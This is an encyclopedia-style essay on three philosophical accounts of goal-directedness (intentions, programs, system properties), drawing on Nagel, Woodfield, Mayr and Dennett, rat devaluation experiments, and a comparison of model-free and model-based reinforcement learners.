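# Three accounts of goal-directedness in organisms and machines: intentions, programs and adaptation

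## What a goal-directed process is, and three ways to define it

A goal-directed process is a process or behaviour that heads towards an end state, its goal, whether or not it gets there. Biologists describe much of what living things do in these terms. A salmon leaves the sea and swims back to the stream where it hatched, a tadpole turns into a frog, and a mammal's body keeps the water in its blood at a nearly constant level. Engineers describe thermostats and missiles that follow a moving target in the same way. Philosophers and biologists have disputed since the 1940s what, if anything, these processes have in common. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, classified the competing definitions in a way that later writers still use. In his John Dewey Lectures at Columbia University in 1977, he compared three definitions, which he named the intentional view, the program view and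 the system-property view.

Explanations that cite a goal are called teleological, from the Greek *telos*, "end". One such explanation is that the salmon swims upstream in order to reach its natal stream. But its arrival is days or weeks away, and a future event cannot move a fish now. The salmon may never arrive, because a bear may catch it or the stream may have dried up, and then the explanation cites an event that never occurs. The tadpole raises the same problem, since no adult frog exists yet to shrink its tail. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave this apparent need for backward causation as one of four reasons why teleology remains controversial in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists the other three: teleology seems to require a special life-force, to attribute minds to things that have none, and to conflict with mechanistic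 explanation.

None of Nagel's three definitions needs a cause in the future. They differ in what they put in the present instead.

On the intentional view, an agent's desire or intention causes the goal-directed process. A woman walks to the station because she wants to catch a train, and she has that desire before she leaves the house, even if the train never comes. Because tadpoles presumably have no desires, the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, whose version Nagel discussed, added a broader concept of a goal, which covers any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

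Defenders of the program view define a goal-directed process as one controlled by coded instructions. In Mayr's version, these instructions are a product of evolution, stored mainly in DNA, and are in place before the process begins. A tadpole develops into a frog because of the instructions in its cells, not because the future frog acts on it.

On the system-property view, which Nagel himself defended, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organized, and it needs neither a wish nor an instruction. The parts react to present conditions in a way that brings the system back on course when something pushes it off. Nagel looked for two marks of such a system: plasticity, the capacity to reach the same end state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistence, the capacity to make compensating changes when a disturbance would otherwise prevent the end state.

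The same process can satisfy more than one of these definitions. The philosopher Patrick Suppes pointed out in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980) that the program view and the system-property view are consistent, and a program might be what makes a system adjust itself. The dispute is over which feature makes the process goal-directed.

### Goals and functions

A function is what a part or trait is for, and it is easy to confuse with a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only processes, activities and behaviours, and the organisms or machines that carry them out, can have goals, whereas any trait can have a function. Nagel discussed functions in a separate lecture and gave them their own formula: during a given period and in a given environment, the function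 of an item in a system is to enable the system to do something. For example, the function of chlorophyll in a green plant with water, carbon dioxide and sunlight is to enable the plant to perform photosynthesis.

A behaviour's goal can seem to differ from its function, even though "the goal of the bird's dance is to attract mates" and "the function of the bird's dance is to attract mates" sound like the same statement. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and an experimenter can confirm this with artificial lamps. The function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since the amount of oxygen normally varies with the sunlight.

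Okasha confirms that light is the main cue for the daily migration, but points out that oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that plankton migrate to avoid predators. A marine biology textbook from Oxford University Press gives a similar account of plankton in the sea, in which a biological clock, reinforced by light, controls the migration. Its convincing explanations for the migration include predation and the energy that cold-blooded animals can save by diving to cooler water. Wright's conclusion still holds in part, since a behaviour can track one thing while natural selection has favoured it for another that happens to accompany the first.

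Okasha is less convinced by Wright's further claim that a function could be a later *consequence* of the goal. Suppose a behaviour achieves a goal, which in turn aids survival or reproduction. A biologist could just as well call the goal itself the function, because reaching it benefits the organism through that later effect. Which link in the chain is called the function is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are clearly separate when they are only correlated, as with light and predators.

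The correction does not resolve another difficulty in the plankton case. The plankton steer by light, but constant light might be their goal, or light might only be the signal they use to reach a safe depth. The evidence from the lamps alone does not settle which it is, but a definition of goal-directedness should.

Some philosophers nevertheless explain functions in terms of goals. Nagel held, roughly, that an item has a function because it contributes to some goal of the system it belongs to. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of shivering, whose function is to contribute to the goal of keeping the human body at 37°C. Anyone who holds this view needs an account of goals first. Philosophers who instead ground functions in the history of natural selection can say what hearts and antlers are for without deciding whether anything in nature has a goal.

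### Seven test cases

Authors in this debate try out their definitions on examples, and seven of these recur often enough to be worth setting out together.

| Case | Candidate end state | Verdict most authors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Water balance in the blood | Water content of about 90 per cent | Goal-directed |
| Tadpole | Adult frog | Goal-directed |
| Salmon | Arrival at the natal stream | Goal-directed, even if the fish never arrives |
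| Thermostat | Room at the set temperature | Goal-directed, though on the intentional view only by analogy |
| Homing missile | Contact with the target | Goal-directed, with the same reservation |
| Knee-jerk reflex | Kick of the lower leg | Not goal-directed |
| Marble in a bowl | Rest at the bottom | Not goal-directed |

The textbook example is the regulation of water in the blood, which Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992). The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking or sweating moves the water content away from 90 per cent, both rates change in the direction and by the amount needed to bring it back. The process has a steady target and corrects deviations in either direction, without any thought by the animal.

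The tadpole's development builds something new, whereas the kidneys and muscles maintain a level. Nagel used the tadpole as an example against Woodfield because Nagel could find nothing in its genetic material that resembles a desire or a belief. The salmon's goal belongs to a whole animal with a nervous system, and the example does not rule out that the salmon has some inner representation of where it is going.

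A thermostat works by negative feedback, in which a gap between the actual and set temperatures triggers a change that closes the gap. A heat-seeking missile pursues an object rather than maintaining a set level. Tugby compares it to a falcon because both follow a moving target and get past obstacles. If that pattern makes the falcon's flight goal-directed, it is hard to see why the missile's flight is not.

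The last two cases test whether a definition is too broad. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, and the kick presumably follows from instructions in the organism's inherited make-up as much as any other reflex does. Nagel still denied that it is goal-directed. Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), gives the reason, which is that the reflex lacks persistence. If a hand blocks the kick, the leg does not take another route. The marble rolls to the bottom from any point on the bowl, and rolls back if someone nudges it, so it appears to have both plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone wants to say that it has a goal.

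These verdicts are judgements that people bring to the debate, and such judgements have changed before. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel noted that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the present classification has an objective basis. Okasha also asks whether goals might be something that people project onto nature. A wrong answer about the marble still counts against a definition, but its defender may sometimes have good reason to reject the common verdict on a single case, provided that the reason is not just the wish to save the definition.

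### What a good account must do

A definition of goal-directedness should sort the cases correctly, and it can fail by being too strict or too broad. A definition that grants goals only to conscious agents excludes the tadpole and the blood, while one that grants them to every system that settles into a steady state no longer distinguishes goal-directed processes from others. Nagel conceded, in a passage that Bedau quotes, that without some further restriction the label would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be superfluous.

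A definition should determine which goal a process has, as well as whether it has one. A salmon's journey takes it to its natal stream, but also takes it into shallow water, uses up its fat reserves and brings it within reach of bears. These are all regular results of swimming upriver, but only the first is a plausible goal.

A definition must also allow for goal-directed processes that fail. A missile that misses was still heading for its target, and a salmon whose stream has dried up is still on its way home. This requirement is in tension with the previous one, because an observer can identify the goal of a successful process from where it stops, but if the process fails, something else has to determine what the goal was.

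A definition must also avoid circularity. Defining goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that occurs for the sake of an end only restates the term. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Suppes saw an important merit of the system-property view in its avoidance of specifically biological notions and of any expression with a teleological flavour. Nagel needed such an analysis to show that explanations of goal-directed processes in biology have, in principle, the same structure as explanations in the physical sciences. Tugby objects that saying a thermostat has its goal because its designer intended it merely explains one teleological notion by another. A defender of the intentional view can accept this and reply that intentions are the right place to stop, but must then explain what gives an intention its own direction.

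Finally, a good account should cover both organisms and machines, or say why it does not. Nagel wanted a single account for human agents, living things without intentions and inanimate systems. Okasha observes that the explanations of how a tadpole becomes a frog, how a salamander regrows a limb and how a salmon finds its stream have little to do with one another, so there may be no single kind of thing to define. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues for a principled division: machines get their purposes from the people who make and use them, while organisms are purposive in their own right, so theories modelled on machines start from the wrong case. Either position could be correct, but a definition that fits the kidney and not the thermostat should explain the difference.

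### From cybernetics to teleonomy, and on to functions

The modern debate owes much to engineering. In the first half of the twentieth century, American psychologists and philosophers such as Edward Tolman and Ralph Barton Perry were already treating purpose as a feature of observable behaviour and comparing organisms to devices like thermostats. The decisive step came in 1943, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed to understand purpose through negative feedback. Nahas recounts how central the idea was to the new field at first. In 1944 Wiener's circle considered calling itself the Teleological Society and founding a periodical called *Teleology* or *Teleologia*, and in March 1946 the first of the Macy conferences met under the title "Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems". By 1948, when Wiener named the field cybernetics, interest in teleology within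 it had largely passed. Nahas tentatively suggests that "information" had replaced it as the term linking organisms and machines. Philosophers continued to work on the older question of purpose, and Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Nagel in 1961 each developed a version of what became the system-property view.

Biologists had a different worry. They wanted to keep describing living things as end-directed without seeming to believe in causes from the future. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling all end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that nobody would take the description as a commitment to goals as efficient causes, that is, as things that bring about their own means. Pittendrigh claimed to have invented the word, and most biologists have believed him, but Hennig has found the adjective in very similar use some twenty years earlier. Mayr adopted the term in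 1961 and by 1974 had tied it to his theory of programs and declared the problem of teleology solved. Woodfield's book followed in 1976, so when Nagel gave his lectures a year later, all three views had recent defenders, including Nagel himself.

By that time attention was already moving to functions. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article with decisively redirecting the debate, and regards much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea. Okasha gives several reasons why goals received less attention: cybernetics went out of fashion, the best-known definitions of goal-directedness ran into trouble, and philosophers who wanted to analyse biologists' language found that biologists speak of functions much more often than goals. His search of the Web of Science database supports the last point. Of 14,105 articles published between 1900 and 2021 with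 "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, only 198 appeared in biology journals, and the largest share came from neuroscience and psychology.

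## Goals as the content of desires and intentions

The intentional view starts from people. A woman with a cough walks to a chemist's shop to buy medicine. She wants the medicine, she believes that walking to the shop will get it for her, and the two states together make her set off. In general, an agent does B in order to achieve G when three conditions hold:

1. The agent desires G.
2. The agent believes that doing B will bring about G, or will at least help to.
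3. That desire and that belief together cause the agent to do B.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett summarizes this idea by saying that "a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants".

The goal is the content of the desire, or what the desire is for. Philosophers often separate desires from intentions, because someone can want to go to two parties on the same evening but sensibly intend to go to only one. The difference matters little for the definition of a goal, since both states exist before the action and have content.

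The account includes the causal condition because people can have a suitable desire and belief and still act for another reason. The woman may want the medicine and know that the shop sells it, but walk there only because a friend works there. Buying medicine is then not the goal of the walk.

If goals are the content of desires and intentions, a person can act for a goal she never achieves. A woman's desire for medicine can make her walk to a shop even if it is closed. What someone seeks need not even exist. For example, people have dug for treasure that nobody buried. The account also distinguishes an action's goal from its other effects. The woman may know that walking wears down her shoes, but she did not set off because she wanted worn shoes. The account depends on a state of her brain being about medicine, and how an inner state gets its content is itself a hard question.

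### Woodfield's theory

Woodfield arrived at this view in *Teleology* (1976) after rejecting theories that refer only to outward behaviour. In a review of the book, Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) describe its imaginary case of a calf with a genetic abnormality that sucks the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. The calf seems to be after the tail, yet nobody could identify that goal by looking for a benefit, because the sucking provides none. Woodfield concluded that the goal must depend on something inside the animal.

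The reviewers illustrate the theory with a man called Pedro, who takes an antibiotic to cure his flu. In the simple version, Pedro wants to cure his flu and believes that an antibiotic will help, and this desire and belief cause him to take one. Woodfield thought that counterexamples defeated the simple version, so the full version has more steps. Pedro's desire and belief produce and then sustain a second desire, to take the antibiotic. This second desire combines with a belief that now is a good moment to produce an inner state that controls his taking it.

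The extra steps exclude certain accidents. Suppose a man wants to wake his brother and believes that dropping a tray would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and the tray falls. His desire and belief caused the crash, but he did not drop the tray in order to wake his brother, because his desire did not guide his hand movements.

Pedro's belief is false, because antibiotics do not work against the flu virus. His goal is still to get well, and the analysis implies this without adjustment.

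Woodfield called this the core concept of a goal, and it requires actual wanting. By itself it would deny goals to plants, simple animals and every machine. Under the broader concept, some of these have goals by analogy, and which ones do depends on how close the analogy must be. According to Quilici Gonzales and colleagues, Woodfield accepted that even a thermostat may have no goal, and suggested that people credit it with one because somebody built it to keep the temperature steady. Bennett, by contrast, uses the thermostat to illustrate the belief-desire structure: it "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch. Bennett denies that the same description fits a vending machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another. Its inner states determine how it responds to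 a coin, but nothing in it relates the response to a result.

### Nagel's reply

Nagel objected that the intentional view covers too little. Okasha quotes Nagel's list of the things whose goals the view cannot account for: organisms incapable of intentions and beliefs, subsystems of organisms, and inanimate systems. Examples would be, respectively, a bacterium that swims towards oxygen, the kidneys and a homing missile.

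This objection is decisive against the core concept if one agrees with Nagel that these things have goals. Woodfield's broader concept was meant to cover them by analogy, so Nagel needed a separate argument against the analogy. He argued that a tadpole's genetic material contains nothing like a desire or a belief.

The argument is persuasive, partly because one desire can produce very different actions, depending on the person's beliefs. The woman who wants cough medicine will walk to the shop, telephone it or ask a neighbour, according to what she thinks will work. Nobody has identified one state in the tadpole's genes that sets an end and another that supplies information about how to achieve it. Okasha agrees that the development of a body is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal, but thinks a weaker claim may still hold, that people who attribute goals to such processes are partly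 treating them as if they were human. That would explain why people talk about tadpoles as they do, but it would not show that a tadpole's development has a goal.

In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Suppes asked anyone who extends the human model to other species to find a formal similarity to human behaviour, much as anatomists compare the structure of eyes across species. He also thought the belief-desire model itself was too far from a plausible psychology, and if he was right, it is an idealisation even when applied to humans.

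### Is an intention already a goal?

Tugby charges that intentions merely explain one teleological notion by another, which would make the intentional view circular. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues, who otherwise accept Woodfield's analysis of purposive behaviour, make a milder complaint. They think that desire and belief may be just as problematic as goal-directed behaviour, and that his book does little to remove this worry. Woodfield's final chapter replaces "S wants P" with "S believes that P is good", but a smoker can want a cigarette without believing that it is good for him. "Good" therefore needs a special sense, and the reviewers observe that in this sense it applies to any object of desire, so the analysis again depends on the notion of desire.

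The circle is vicious unless desire can be defined without using the idea of a goal. One proposed definition is that a desire for G is a state that tends to cause an action whenever it combines with a belief that the action would bring about G. This definition refers to causes and contents, but not purposes. It does refer to belief, and a matching definition of belief would refer to desire, so the two have to be defined together, as "buyer" and "seller" are, but this seems harmless.

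The content of desires and intentions is harder to explain. If we can explain why a state is about G only by saying that the state is *for* bringing about G, the account again relies on a teleological notion. That notion would probably be function rather than goal, and a philosopher who grounds functions in natural selection could accept it. The charge of circularity shows that the intentional view is incomplete without a theory of content, but not that the view is circular.

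Some people doubt that desires and intentions have contents. The ethologist David McFarland argued that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed and that natural selection has deluded people into thinking it is. Okasha traces this view to McFarland's disbelief in mental representation. On the intentional view, McFarland's conclusion follows from that disbelief, because nobody can have a goal without desires that represent something. Anyone who is more certain that people have goals than that brains contain representations therefore has a reason to look for a different definition of a goal.

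### Testing rats for desires and beliefs

If goals require desires, only organisms with desires have goals, but people disagree widely about which organisms those are. Okasha mentions the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, and the botanist Anthony Trewavas, who maintains that plants are literally intelligent. Psychologists have tried to test the question experimentally, mostly with rats. They use "goal-directed" more narrowly than Nagel or Mayr did. An insect that flies towards a light has a goal in Nagel's or Mayr's sense, but a psychologist would want evidence that a desire and a belief, rather than an instinct, produced the flight.

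The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for an action that is goal-directed in this narrow sense. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. The belief criterion requires it to depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome. An action that fails either criterion is a habit, triggered by a stimulus such as the sight of a lever. Dickinson's 2016 definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science), adds that the desire and the belief must interact in a way that makes the action rational as a means to the goal. These criteria make the belief-desire model testable in the laboratory. According to *Actions and Habits* (2018), experimenters assess the desire criterion by changing the value of the outcome, while the belief criterion requires that this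 change affect the action through the causal link between action and outcome.

The usual procedure has three stages. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then it eats some pellets without pressing the lever and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Finally, it gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces pellets. If it did, the rat could learn during this stage that pressing leads to something unpleasant. Because no pellets arrive, a rat that presses less than untreated rats must be combining what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food.

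In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), a report of two experiments, Adams and Dickinson also gave their rats a second food that did not depend on pressing. This allowed a comparison between rats averse to the food they had worked for and rats averse to the free food. According to Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006), the rats were trained with 50 rewards at one per press and 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses. The rats were sensitive to the changed value of the food, as the desire criterion requires.

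Adams then tested whether practice makes a difference, in a series of experiments published in 1982 that Nelson describes in detail. In 1983, Dickinson and two colleagues compared reward schedules. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, a press brings food only after some time has passed, so extra presses bring very little.

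| Training before the food lost its value | Did the rats press less? |
|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one per press | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one per press | No |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, within 2 days | Yes |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |
| 100 earned rewards, plus enough free food to match rats that earned 500 | No |
| Short training on a ratio schedule | Yes |
| Short training on an interval schedule | No |

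The rats with 500 rewards had learned to dislike the pellets as much as the other rats had. When Adams let the lever deliver pellets again, all the rats with an aversion pressed less than the controls. So the overtrained rats had been pressing for food they no longer wanted. Repetition alone does not explain this, since rats that pressed about 500 times within two days remained sensitive to the food's loss of value, while free food made other rats insensitive to it without extra presses.

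Dickinson and three colleagues tested the causal knowledge more directly in 1998. Rats earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then added a sugar solution that arrived at random about every 30 seconds, except that pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats that had earned 120 pellets per lever learned not to press that lever, while those that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

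A rat's desires also differ from its bodily needs. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for liquid sugar. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats switched to the action that produced the liquid only if they had first had a chance to drink it while thirsty. This suggests that rats act on what they have learned about an outcome's value in their current state, rather than on need alone.

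The effect of overtraining is less regular than textbook summaries suggest. Nelson points to experiments by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla in which rats learned several actions for several rewards and stayed sensitive to the outcome despite long practice. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that this sensitivity even appeared to grow with training. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats on an interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days, and only those trained for 8 days pressed less for a devalued food. Habits have been even harder to produce in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts in the laboratory. Long practice can make an action independent of its outcome, but we can't tell from the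 number of repetitions whether it has.

For the intentional view, the timing matters less than the finding that two lever presses that look the same can have different causes. Nelson reports that when researchers inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in overtrained rats, the rats' pressing became sensitive to the value of the food again. Nelson infers that the rats had never lost their knowledge of what the lever did, and that something had suppressed it. If so, an overtrained rat can have the relevant belief without that belief causing it to press, and only the causal condition in the definition prevents such pressing from counting as goal-directed.

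Some human habits are hard to explain on this view. Nelson cites a diary entry from a study of absent-mindedness. The diarist meant to fetch the car but, while passing through the back porch, stopped to put on boots and a gardening jacket. This would naturally be described as dressing for the garden, although no desire to garden caused it. A defender of the view can reply that the movements only looked as if they had a goal, or that the habit inherits its goal from earlier occasions when the desire was present. The second reply, however, bases the goal on the person's history rather than on a present desire.

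### Does the belief criterion demand too much?

Okasha, following Peter Carruthers and others, considers the belief criterion too strict. An animal that can learn which of its actions produces a reward, and relearn it when an experimenter changes the arrangement, has what it needs for reasoning of the form "if I did this, I would get that", but acting on desires and beliefs might require less. A creature born with an unrevisable belief that digging produces worms would satisfy all three conditions of the definition whenever it dug because it wanted worms, but it would fail Dickinson's test. Meeting the criterion is therefore better treated as evidence of a belief than as a requirement for having one.

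Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object to inferring causal knowledge from sensitivity to devaluation. The inference assumes that the animal treats its own lever press as an intervention in the world, which is what an experimenter should be testing. A rat might instead press less because the lever reminds it of pellets that it now dislikes.

Okasha replaces the belief criterion with a looser standard, under which behaviour counts as goal-directed in the psychologist's sense when it is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without desires and beliefs. Researchers have argued in roughly this way about wild animals. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young, and adjusts the display to the predator's position and movements. Carolyn Ristau concluded that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. Scrub jays delay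 hiding food, or hide it in concealed places, if other birds are watching. Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson credit them with beliefs, desires and memories, and argue that alternative explanations fail.

The weakness of the standard is that someone may later think of a simple explanation. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, seems to illustrate this. It surveys the ground and then takes a roundabout route to its prey, often losing sight of the prey on the way, as though it had made a plan. According to Louise Barrett, whose account Okasha reports, experiments show that the spider does not plan. The spider turns towards or away from horizontal lines in its field of view, and this rule of thumb is enough to trace the most direct route.

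Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. In *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016), Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson put *Portia* and related spiders on a tower from which they could see two boxes, only one of which held prey. To reach a box, the spiders had to climb down and take one of two walkways, and they could no longer see the prey once they had left the tower. Spiders of all 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one, although some had to pass the start of the wrong one first. A rule about horizontal lines may well guide the spider's eyes while it is on the tower, but it cannot fully explain a choice made after the prey has disappeared from view. To make that choice, the spider must retain some information about where the prey was or how to get there. This is an inner state about something absent, which is more than Barrett's account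 allows. The experiment does not show that the spiders meet Dickinson's criteria, because it did not test what they would do if they stopped wanting the prey.

### Two learners at a lever

The comparison is clearer in machines, because an engineer can look up what they store. In reinforcement learning, a system uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take. If two such systems were in the rat's situation, each could press a lever for food, for a reward of 10, or wait, for a reward of 1.

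The first learner is *model-free*. It stores one number per action and adjusts it after every reward by a rule such as

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value).

After enough practice, the system has stored "press = 10" and "wait = 1", so it presses. It has no record of why pressing is worth 10.

The second learner is *model-based*. It stores what each action leads to and, separately, what each outcome is worth. In this case, it stores that pressing gives food with probability 1 and that food is worth 10. To choose, it multiplies these to get 10 for pressing, compares that with 1 for waiting, and also presses, so an observer could not yet tell the two learners apart.

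The engineer reduces the value of food to 0 while the lever is out of reach, as the lithium chloride did for the rats, and then brings the lever back. The model-based learner computes 1 × 0 = 0, which is less than the 1 for waiting, and does not press. The model-free learner still has "press = 10" and presses, as an overtrained rat does. If worthless food follows each press, the stored number falls to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625, so the learner presses four times before it prefers to wait. If no food comes at all, as in the rat experiments, the number falls in the same way, but it would have done so even if the food had kept its value.

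The belief criterion also separates the two learners. Suppose the engineer disconnects the lever from the food supply and the model-based learner finds out, perhaps from a demonstration. It changes its probability that pressing brings food from 1 to 0 and stops pressing, although food is still worth 10 to it. The model-free learner has no such probability to change. Bennett's thermostat would also fail this criterion. It responds at once when someone turns down the dial, which looks a little like a change of desire. But if someone cuts the wire to the boiler, it keeps closing its switch, because it stores nothing about what the switch does.

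A programmer could write the model-based learner in a few lines of code, and hardly anyone would say that this program wants food in Woodfield's core sense. Under the broader concept, the case for saying that it has a goal is much stronger than the case for the tadpole's genes. One stored number works like a desire and another like a belief. Each can change without the other, and together they determine the action. This is the kind of formal similarity that Suppes asked for. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as having whatever goals help to predict its behavior, and so would not need to examine its internal workings.

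The division into a belief part and a desire part may be a simplification. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning separates the description of the world from the reward, and proposes a framework in which both emerge together from the agent's goal. Changing such an agent's goal could also change which situations it distinguishes. If animals work this way, devaluation experiments would be harder to interpret, because an experimenter could not assume that the animal's picture of the world stays fixed while the value of the food changes.

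In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin discusses artificial agency mainly by contrasting reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to match its outputs to correct answers that a trainer supplies. Both kinds of system learn to give particular outputs for particular inputs, which satisfies an earlier philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, but Butlin counts only the reinforcement learners as agents. Their training is sensitive to what an output leads to, so they learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs, as a chess program does when it gives up a piece to win the game.

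Another paper by Butlin, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search ahead through a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. For the model-based learner at the lever, the reasons for pressing are the worth of the food and the effect of the press. The model-free learner has only habits by Dickinson's criteria, but it can have minimal agency even while it presses for food that is worth nothing, because Butlin's minimal agency does not require a desire or a belief.

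## Attributing goals because they predict behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we rarely need to look inside a system the way the engineer looked inside the two learners at the lever, because people successfully attribute desires and beliefs without doing so.

From 1971 onwards, Dennett distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. His main example was a chess computer. On the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to the machine's materials. This works for anything in principle, but nobody could calculate a chess move from the voltages in the circuits. On the *design stance*, we assume that the machine works as its designer intended, and someone who knows the program can trace its next step. On the *intentional stance*, we assume that the machine wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will move as a rational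 player would. A player who leaves her queen undefended can then predict that the computer will take it, even if she knows nothing about programs or circuits. Each step away from physics saves work but adds a way of being wrong, because a machine with a loose wire may not work as designed, and one that does work as designed may still blunder.

Dennett also held that to have beliefs and desires just is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. This drops the causal condition from the intentional view. On this account, a woman is walking to the chemist's shop to get cough medicine if that description predicts what she does, including that she tries another shop if the first is closed. Her desire for the medicine doesn't have to be a single state of her brain.

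Attributing a goal is justified only if it yields predictions that a simpler description does not. Otherwise the intentional stance would fit everything equally well and be worthless. Dennett considered a lectern described as believing it is in the best possible place and wanting to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but anyone could have predicted that from its weight. By this standard a thermostat barely qualifies, a chess computer qualifies while it plays chess, and a person qualifies almost all the time.

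Dennett drew no sharp line along this scale. Okasha reports that, for Dennett, the only question is whether the intentional stance helps us study a behaviour, and it is a mistake to ask whether the behaviour really stems from beliefs and desires or only looks as if it does. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, since most biological attributes come in degrees, but adds that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on either side.

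### Prediction and possession

Realists about the mind object that attributing desires to a system can predict its behaviour even if it has none. Ned Block made this point in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. Treating it as a thoughtful speaker would predict its replies well, but it only looks up entries in a list. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the same worry about animals: attributing intentions to them helps us predict what they do, but does not establish that they have any. The paper cites Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who argued that only strict laboratory tests can show that animals have intentions. On that view, seeing an animal walk up to food is not enough.

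Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that the patterns are there whether or not anyone notices them. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if the description gets a few items wrong. Ten thousand dots that alternate between black and white contain a real pattern, even with a few misprints. In an earlier essay, Dennett had imagined Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Earth and so never need the intentional stance. They could foresee each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but they would miss that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements and that the market would have reacted in the same way. This possibility of reaching the same result through different movements is close to Nagel's plasticity.

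This answers the charge that goals are arbitrary inventions, but it is less satisfying to a realist who accepts that there is a pattern and asks what produces it. As long as the food at the lever keeps its value, "it wants the food" predicts the model-free learner's behaviour as well as the model-based learner's. A defender of Dennett can reply that the stance must also predict what a system would do in other circumstances. "It wants the food" then fails for the model-free learner, which keeps pressing the lever after the food has become worthless. Many of the realist's examples become less convincing in this way once someone tests the system further.

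The hard cases are pairs of systems that would behave alike in every circumstance and differ only internally, like a human speaker and Block's machine. Okasha observes that no experiment on behaviour could distinguish real intentions from a perfect imitation, so whether they differ is a philosophical question. It also has little practical urgency, because Block's list would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any machine that could match a person over a long conversation would have to work in some other way.

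### Do we project goals onto nature?

If people attribute goals by taking a certain stance, the usual list of goal-directed processes may depend on who drew it up. Okasha notes that Nagel and Mayr disagreed about how to define goal-directedness, but both took the list for granted, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against it. They assumed that goal-directed processes form a *natural kind*, a class whose members share something regardless of how people classify them, as samples of copper do.

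Okasha has three reasons to doubt this. First, the term is rare in biology journals, which suggests that biologists can do without it. He grants that this proves little, because, as Nagel pointed out, people can attribute a goal without using the word. Second, the processes on the list vary widely, and include the early folding of an embryo, tissue repair, foraging, writing an article and the running of an engine. Third, many psychology experiments suggest that people, from a young age, see intention and purpose where there is none. This tendency may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, and scientists and philosophers may share it.

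None of these reasons is decisive. Processes with different mechanisms can still share an important structure. Natural selection, for example, works through very different traits in bacteria and birds, but biologists still regard it as one process. A bias towards seeing purposes shows only that the list could be mistaken.

Together, though, they allow for an alternative, which Okasha calls projectivism. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells may have nothing in common except their effect on us. The display looks as if the firefly were consciously aiming at something, and the immune system looks as if someone had designed it for a purpose. Nagel's objection to Woodfield, that nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles wanting, doesn't count against projectivism, which locates the resemblance in the observer's reaction.

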